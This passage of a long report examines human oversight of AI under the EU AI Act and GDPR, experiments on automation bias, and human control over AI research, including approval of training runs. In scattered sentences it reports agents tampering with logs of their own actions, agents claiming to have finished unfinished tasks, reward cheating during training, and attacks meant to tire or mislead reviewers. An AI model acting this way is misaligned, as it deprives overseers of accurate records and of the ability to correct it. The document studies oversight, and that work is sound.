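| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspending automatic refusals without losing the applications in progress | Causal power |

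The list covers knowledge and power fairly well. It is weaker on self-control, because (b) requires only awareness, and people can know about a bias and still have it. It doesn't mention intentions.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a loan officer may have an override button and still need a manager's permission to press it. Neither article deals with bonuses based on how many applications an officer clears, which could discourage her from reviewing each one carefully.

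The two articles also leave a gap. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly require the deployer to carry out the specified measures. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but these duties may not include setting up a complicated oversight procedure.

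Regulators will find all this hard to check. As Bauer (2026) stresses in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 requires that a person be *able* to override the system. In draft guidelines on which it consulted until June 2026, the European Commission likewise said that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. But an inspector mostly sees procedure, such as a training certificate or a name on an organisation chart. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's requirements into a list of compliance checks. All seven for human oversight concern processes and safeguards, and none is an empirical test, whereas those for robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks. A bank could also test its loan officers by slipping some wrong scores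 into their work and counting how many they caught.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Bauer, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

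Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, depends on whether a human took part, so an employee who rubber-stamps every output might be enough to satisfy it. They think a prepared overseer who monitors the system and can intervene, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, could protect people better. In practice, the two articles differ less than this suggests. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that token human involvement does not count under Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority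 and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a loan officer make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. Article 14 also requires human approval before action in at least one case. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

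*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says of automated decisions that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. As Crick (2026) summarises the committee's reasoning in *Human rights in the loop*, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Independence is a stricter standard than awareness of automation bias. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs to be allowed to act on that view and be able to do so in practice in the time available.

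The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended that the government introduce an AI bill, a new regulator and compulsory evaluation of powerful models. These recommendations have not changed the law. The committee also complained that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and it wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. A loan officer, for example, cannot correct a fault in a system's training, however independent she is.

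### When an agent acts faster than anyone can step in

A loan refusal is a single decision that a person can examine before it takes effect, but AI agents often make many decisions in quick succession. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests. If the professor had to approve every action, she would have little reason to use the agent, but if she looked only at weekly totals, she would find out about mistakes after they had caused harm.

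Speed is only part of the problem, because someone who reviews decisions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In one example, a professor's AI agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over the week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this, but she could have approved each refusal without noticing the pattern.

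Baum and colleagues explain this by separating the immediate reasons for an action from the longer-term plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may brake and merge for the right immediate reasons but still put speed first when its passenger wanted to get home safely. People who supervise single actions mostly see the immediate reasons.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume, as Article 14(4) does, that overseers can follow what an agent is doing in real time and then halt or reverse it. They note that a kill switch works well only if someone has worked out beforehand what should trigger it. But an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something that nobody thought of. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to go back to, and there is none once the agent has sent a confidential manuscript to a journalist.

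Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight before the agent acts. The person responsible first writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person. Afterwards, the person reads the record of what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the instructions. The professor might add that students come before journalists, or that the agent must ask her before it turns away the same student a second time.

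The proposal builds on the supervisory control that Thomas Sheridan studied in the 1960s. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and automation makes it harder, so the proposal relies more on the steps before and after it. The paper argues that this is compatible with Article 14. Writing the instructions could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow them and keeps readable records.

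Instructions do nothing if the agent ignores them, so the proposal relies on technical barriers as well as on training the agent to comply. Reading the record afterwards can also mislead, because agents in one study the authors cite reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An organisation can also write instructions and hold reviews just for show. The authors accept that this could happen under their scheme, and claim only that the scheme would make it easier to spot.

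They also doubt that current systems meet their requirements, and conclude that organisations should put off high-risk uses of agents until the systems do. This position is demanding, but more consistent than requiring oversight and then accepting whatever oversight is feasible.

The paper covers one person supervising one or more agents. It does not cover agents that negotiate with one another or institutions that act as overseers. Both matter inside an AI company, and both played a part in the Hugging Face case.

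### What approving a training run would take

Article 14 does not cover the decisions of the executive who signs off an AI company's training runs after reading two-page summaries written by agents. The article concerns high-risk systems in use, and the Act exempts most research. Sterz and colleagues do not count engineering decisions as oversight either, but their conditions fit her job reasonably well because it is to keep what others propose from causing harm. Suppose the next proposal is for the company's largest run yet, lasting three months.

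The overseer would need to know what is new about the training run, especially what it will reward and what else those rewards might teach the model. For example, someone at OpenAI could have asked whether agents trained to delegate would also look for one another when they were meant to work alone. She would need a list of what went wrong with the previous model, including anything still unexplained, like the note that an agent left for other agents in May 2026. She should know which tools and networks the model can reach during training. She would also need a forecast of the model's abilities, with a margin of error, or she could not tell halfway through the run that they were developing unexpectedly.

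The source of this information matters as much as its content. To be independent in the Joint Committee's sense, she would need people who can read the raw records and repeat some of the tests without the agents' help. She must be able to tell a bad proposal from a good one, though she does not have to follow every line of code. The company could test this ability by occasionally giving her a proposal with a serious flaw planted in it.

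An overseer would need to keep her power after she signs off on a training run. In one of OpenAI's training runs, cheating became more common as the run went on, so a decision on the first day could not have taken it into account. She would need to be able to pause the run, change its rewards, or keep the finished model away from the company's own systems. She could also set conditions in advance, such as pausing training if the model starts to tamper with its logs. Pausing is easier here than with an agent that sends emails, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from one of them. But resuming from a saved copy does not undo anything the model has already done outside the company.

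The overseer's veto could also have no effect in practice. The chief executive might routinely overrule her. Staff, or AI agents instructed to finish the project, might split a run she refused into smaller ones that don't need her approval.

A reviewer might be formally free to refuse approval and still find it very hard, because a refusal could leave tens of thousands of chips idle and let a competitor get ahead. Her pay should therefore not depend on when the model comes out, and the head of the project should not be able to dismiss her. She should not have to justify a refusal at greater length than an approval. She also needs enough time, which she doesn't have if the summary arrives on Friday evening and staff have booked the chips for Monday.

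The number of runs she refuses would, by itself, be weak evidence of whether her oversight is meaningful. If she approved all forty in a year, she may have done so without real scrutiny, or researchers may have dropped their weaker ideas because they knew she would refuse them. If she had sometimes delayed a run or attached conditions to it, that would be better evidence.

An outsider would need more than a list of signatures to judge whether a human was able to intervene. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary activity log cannot establish this, because it shows only that an action took place and whether it was permitted. The record must also show that someone had the authority to intervene and enough time to do it. Janssen has planned an experiment to test the argument with expert panels but has not reported results. For a training run, the company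 would have to record when the executive received the evidence, what she could have done about it, and how long she had.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the run would have stopped if the person who signed off on it had found a good reason to stop it. Tracing requires that someone understood the run. Probably no single person understands all of a frontier training run, so a company could reasonably have several people answer for the parts they know, with one of them able to refuse the whole run. But if agents chose the rewards and nobody at the company can explain the choice, that part of the run fails the tracing condition, however senior the person who signed. The reasoning that Baum and colleagues apply to high-risk agents implies that the company should then hold the run until someone can explain the choice.

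## How well do people oversee AI in practice?

An executive could have a real veto, good information and plenty of time, and still fail to notice that a training run is dangerous. Researchers measure such failures by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they correct the errors. Most of the experiments concern loans, job applications, medical images and criminal cases, but several from 2026 involve people who supervise AI agents.

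### What earlier research found

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) compares what governments expect of overseers with research on how well people do the job. Green collected 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials were free to override it, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. All three approaches depend on people being able to tell when the machine is wrong, and most of the research Green reviewed found that they can't do this reliably. Police in London, for example, thought the matches from a live face recognition system were right three times as often as they were. American judges did override software that scores defendants' risk, but often to jail people whom the software would have released.

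Overseers can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. The judges regularly overrode the software and, on Green's evidence, mostly made things worse, yet some regulators treat frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful oversight.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The paper compares results across these different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

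When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so these are mostly tests of a human in the loop.

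In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so the findings depend a little on how well those checks caught the agents' errors.

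### Recruiters, bankers and a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany acted as employers or lenders. Each looked at 12 pairs of people from the first group and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if the chosen person had done well.

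About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored applicants' gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used them and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality.

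The professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above another, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, and their overrides did not prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

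The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Real recruiters have more at stake than the few euros on offer in the study, but their software probably won't come with a warning that it discriminates.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a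 session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison may overstate the check's advantage, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. But wrong approvals were also common in a study that was not published to promote a product. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action separately approved about 40% of those seven. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because more than a third of the actions they saw were bad.

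Some users stop reviewing individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

People can stop approving each of an AI agent's actions and still oversee it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when they think it necessary. It is unknown whether they interrupted at the right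 moments.

### Why overseers miss errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments in which doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI suggested a wrong answer or missed a cancer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI.

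People leave some AI errors uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

The bias toward accepting AI advice is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US Army cadets at West Point and members of the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

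Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits this explanation, although tiredness could also explain it. The habit of approving requests can persist after the system gets worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola describes research in which people came to rely on tools that gave direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors.

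The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes these problems worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier experiments had conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Time pressure probably matters most when checking is slow. A doctor can look at a scan again in seconds, but a programmer has to read a long script to know what it does. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the time available, the risk and their trust in the agent.

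An organisation can discourage staff from disagreeing with an AI system without forbidding it. Spatola points to productivity targets and managers who approve of following the system. Some public agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which could discourage justified overrides as well as careless ones. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so a company that wants them to resist a biased system would have to tell them to.

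Finally, overseers may lose the skill they need to judge the work once a machine does it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

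A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before. With only 13 doctors, the trial cannot rule out a modest loss of skill, and a few months with AI may be too short for doctors to forget much.

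### Why a more accurate system can be harder to oversee

Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. An overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, that is, if the overseer fixes more outputs than she spoils. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she catches half its errors, she can wrongly override up to 5.6% of its correct outputs and still break even. If the AI is right 99% of the time and she still catches half its errors, the limit falls to 0.5%. As the AI improves, an overseer who used to improve the results may therefore start to make them worse, even if she is as careful as before.

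An overseer may well become less careful as errors become rarer and she gets less practice at the work. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the judgement she had gained from drafting them herself. Green adds that judging a prediction can be harder than making one, especially when the system is better than the overseer and nobody can see how it reached its answer.

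People may benefit little from the accuracy of an AI system they use. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The formula and most of the experiments count every mistake equally, but in safety decisions some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose letting a dangerous training run go ahead is twenty times as bad as holding up a safe one. Then, even if 99% of proposals are safe, an overseer who catches half the dangerous runs can hold up about 10% of the safe ones and still do more good than harm. So the results of Vaccaro and colleagues are good evidence that people often make an accurate system less accurate on average, but they do not show that it would be better to let the system decide alone.

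### Who takes the blame

If overseers often cannot catch errors, requiring human oversight may protect organisations more than the people affected. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

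The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of people like the detective a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), whose title is modelled on "greenwashing", accuses companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. The paper traces the metaphor to robotics, where information goes from sensors to a controller and instructions go back to the machine. Software that scores loan applicants usually has no such loop, so the phrase doesn't explain what the loan officer sees, when she can step in, or whether her stepping in makes any difference.

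The phrase may still reassure the public. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* discusses research in which people reacted more favourably to AI when a human was involved, partly because they assumed the human added something valuable. The EU's data protection supervisor warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability (EDPS (2025)).

Wilson and colleagues make a good case that the phrase is uninformative, but they present no evidence on how often companies use it to mislead. They propose surveys and workplace studies to find out what reviewers do. They also go too far in suggesting that better models may lead to worse outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse than the AI alone, but this can still be better than people do without AI. For example, people who used AI to look for fake hotel reviews did worse than the AI, but much better than they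 had done without it.

An overseer can be useful even if she risks becoming a scapegoat. A hospital could unfairly blame a doctor for missing one of an AI system's errors even though she caught many others. The remedy is to hold the hospital and the system's developer responsible for their own choices, whether or not the doctor keeps overseeing the system.

### What has helped

Oversight has clearly worked in some cases. The Parliament Magazine mentions safety drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time and British child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

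Sánchez describes the best evidence that people and AI can work well together, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. They had 44% less reading to do and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. The trial did not test the AI alone or count how often radiologists corrected it, so it is better evidence about using AI than about overseeing it.

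Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer is the best-supported change to how they see a system's output. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance or improved decisions. It also takes up some of the time that the AI was meant to save.

AI explanations have a more mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. The results may differ because explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task alone, as *Trusting the Tool* and Spatola both say. For example, a highlighted spot on a scan is quicker to check than a list of the factors behind a credit score. The content of the explanation also matters. In a simulated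 parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer decisions.

Training seems to be of limited help. According to Green, it reduces some forms of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors who had taken an AI course. Practice may not be enough either. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore a poor algorithm over several rounds, even after reading an explanation of how it worked.

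Changing the workload looks more promising, if people get a different job and not just less of the same one. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they divided a task than when both did all of it. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so something other than dividing the task may explain it. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan may be easier to disagree with, but it also gives the user more to judge.

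Giving people fewer requests to approve does not by itself make them review those requests better. In Yan's experiment, some participants set standing rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. They faced about 11 requests instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% for those who reviewed everything. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until they were busy. They then approved most of what the agent asked for.

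An automated check can catch much of what people miss. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. In real sessions Anthropic had flagged for review, serious harm the user had not asked for was less common with the check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The check makes the agent safer, but it hands the decision to another AI system, which somebody then has to oversee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

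There is less direct evidence on incentives. Spatola argues that people need a reason to scrutinise an explanation before it can help them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with accountability. But accountability can backfire if an organisation punishes overseers only for disagreeing with the machine. It would probably work better if the organisation also counted the errors they let through, which requires knowing the right answers.

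### From loan offices to AI laboratories

Researchers at an AI company know far more about AI than a loan officer, and they can often read the records or rerun a test. But expertise did not protect the doctors in Sánchez's review, and the World Economic Forum piece cites flight simulator studies in which professional pilots who had the information to catch a fault still made errors about 55% of the time. Experts, like everyone else, get used to a reliable machine. The results on effort, rare errors and pressure from employers probably carry over to AI companies, where delays can also be expensive.

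The results on loans and medical scans may overstate how well people would oversee AI research, because those experiments have known right answers. An experimenter knows which scans show cancer, and a bank eventually learns who repaid. In AI research, it may take months to find out whether a reward chosen by AI agents has taught a model to cheat. Experts who rarely find out that they were wrong have little chance to learn when to distrust the system.

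Most of the experiments also involve systems that make honest mistakes. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI's agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, so their overseers could not fully trust the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that someone had turned an agent against them. It also points out that an action may look harmless and be dangerous only because of what came before it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or to reassure them with harmless-looking summaries. An executive who relies on summaries written by the agents she oversees would be easy to mislead this way.

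There is little public data on overseers inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the number of times its own staff stepped in per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't show whether staff stepped in less because there was less to correct or because they were checking less closely.

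Some of the remedies would be easy to adopt. An executive could write down what she expects a training run to do, and what would worry her, before she reads the agents' proposal. Staff could ask agents for evidence that is quicker to check than to produce, such as a test that anyone can rerun. This would work for a claim that a program runs faster, but much less well for a claim that a new reward is safe.

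Green proposes that before public agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The same rule would suit AI companies, which could meet it by planting flaws in the work their staff review. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is a start, but its subjects were hired testers making a single click. A harder test would check whether senior researchers notice a flaw in a month of work by agents they have come to trust.

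## How much of AI development do people still decide?

Before planting flaws in its agents' work, a company would have to know which of that work its researchers still look at. This varies a lot by activity. For example, agents can write nearly all of a company's code while people choose every project, or people can approve every result without having chosen any of the experiments behind it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating the findings. For questions of control, it is enough to distinguish writing code, running experiments, choosing research directions and approving results. Epoch's scheme has no separate phase for approval, because approval may be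 needed at several stages, whether for a plan, a code change or a finished model.

### Writing code

AI agents have taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

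The share of code an agent writes is a poor measure of how much it decides. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to make a training program save its progress every ten minutes instead of every hour, and the agent writes all 300 lines of code needed to do it. The engineer still made the decision. In another project, an engineer writes 300 lines by hand and an agent changes one number, which sets how much the training rewards a model for passing tests. With that change, the agent has made the choice most likely to affect how the model behaves.

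Producing most of the code doesn't by itself mean controlling development. Compilers, the programs that translate programmers' instructions into a form chips can run, have produced nearly all machine code for decades while people decided what software to build. But a compiler doesn't choose what a program should do, whereas an agent fills in whatever the engineer left open. Anthropic reports that its staff now supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The 80% figure therefore shows that people have stopped choosing many of the details, but not whether those details matter.

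Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code was for work nobody would otherwise have done, such as 800 long-postponed fixes for one class of errors. Thomas Kwa of METR, in an analysis that some colleagues dispute, considers what happens if research also needs work other than coding. If that work took half of researchers' time before agents arrived, and nothing can replace it, even instant coding could at most double their output.

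Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found it weak evidence, for reasons including its sample size, its framing, and METR's past research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

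### Running experiments

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio measures activity, not output. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that it had more compute to run them on.

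Agents do best when somebody else has set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more freedom. They had Claude look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw the score, read what the other agents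 had found and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the humans closed 20%. But the contest was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

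Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Human guidance on method seems to add little once people have defined the problem. But people had chosen the ten problems and validated the tests that defined success, and those tests replaced much of the supervision a person would otherwise have provided.

Everyday research has fewer such tests, and people step in more. Over six months, OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but people intervened at least once in more than half of them. Agents' results can also fail to carry over to other models. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement on a safety problem, compared with 23% for two researchers who worked for about a week, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company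 sells.

### Choosing what to research

OpenAI states that people "still set our research priorities" and reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is weaker evidence of human control than it seems because, like a share of code, it measures volume, and plans are short. If an agent wrote one page of plans and a million lines of code, planning would be a tiny fraction of its output even if everyone followed the plans.

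Tests of research judgement, which researchers call "taste", show where agents could take over if companies let them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions and designed the next ones. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

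Models do worse at judging which project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and another human researcher would score an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so almost none of the models clearly beat guessing.

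Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% by having the researchers discuss the proposals, keeping only verdicts they felt strongly about, and dropping pairs with similar scores. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time. So people are better than models at recognising a much better proposal, but when proposals are close in quality, there may be no expert judgement for a model to match.

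Anthropic tested Claude's judgement in the middle of a project. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Always following Claude would have helped in the first set and hurt in the second, and a researcher cannot tell at the time which kind of moment she is in.

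A similar pattern appears in political economy, where *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse, with models matching researchers' broad directions but falling far behind on concrete approaches. It scored proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published the following year, which penalises good ideas that nobody else had. "Taste" evidently covers several skills, and a model may have one without the others.

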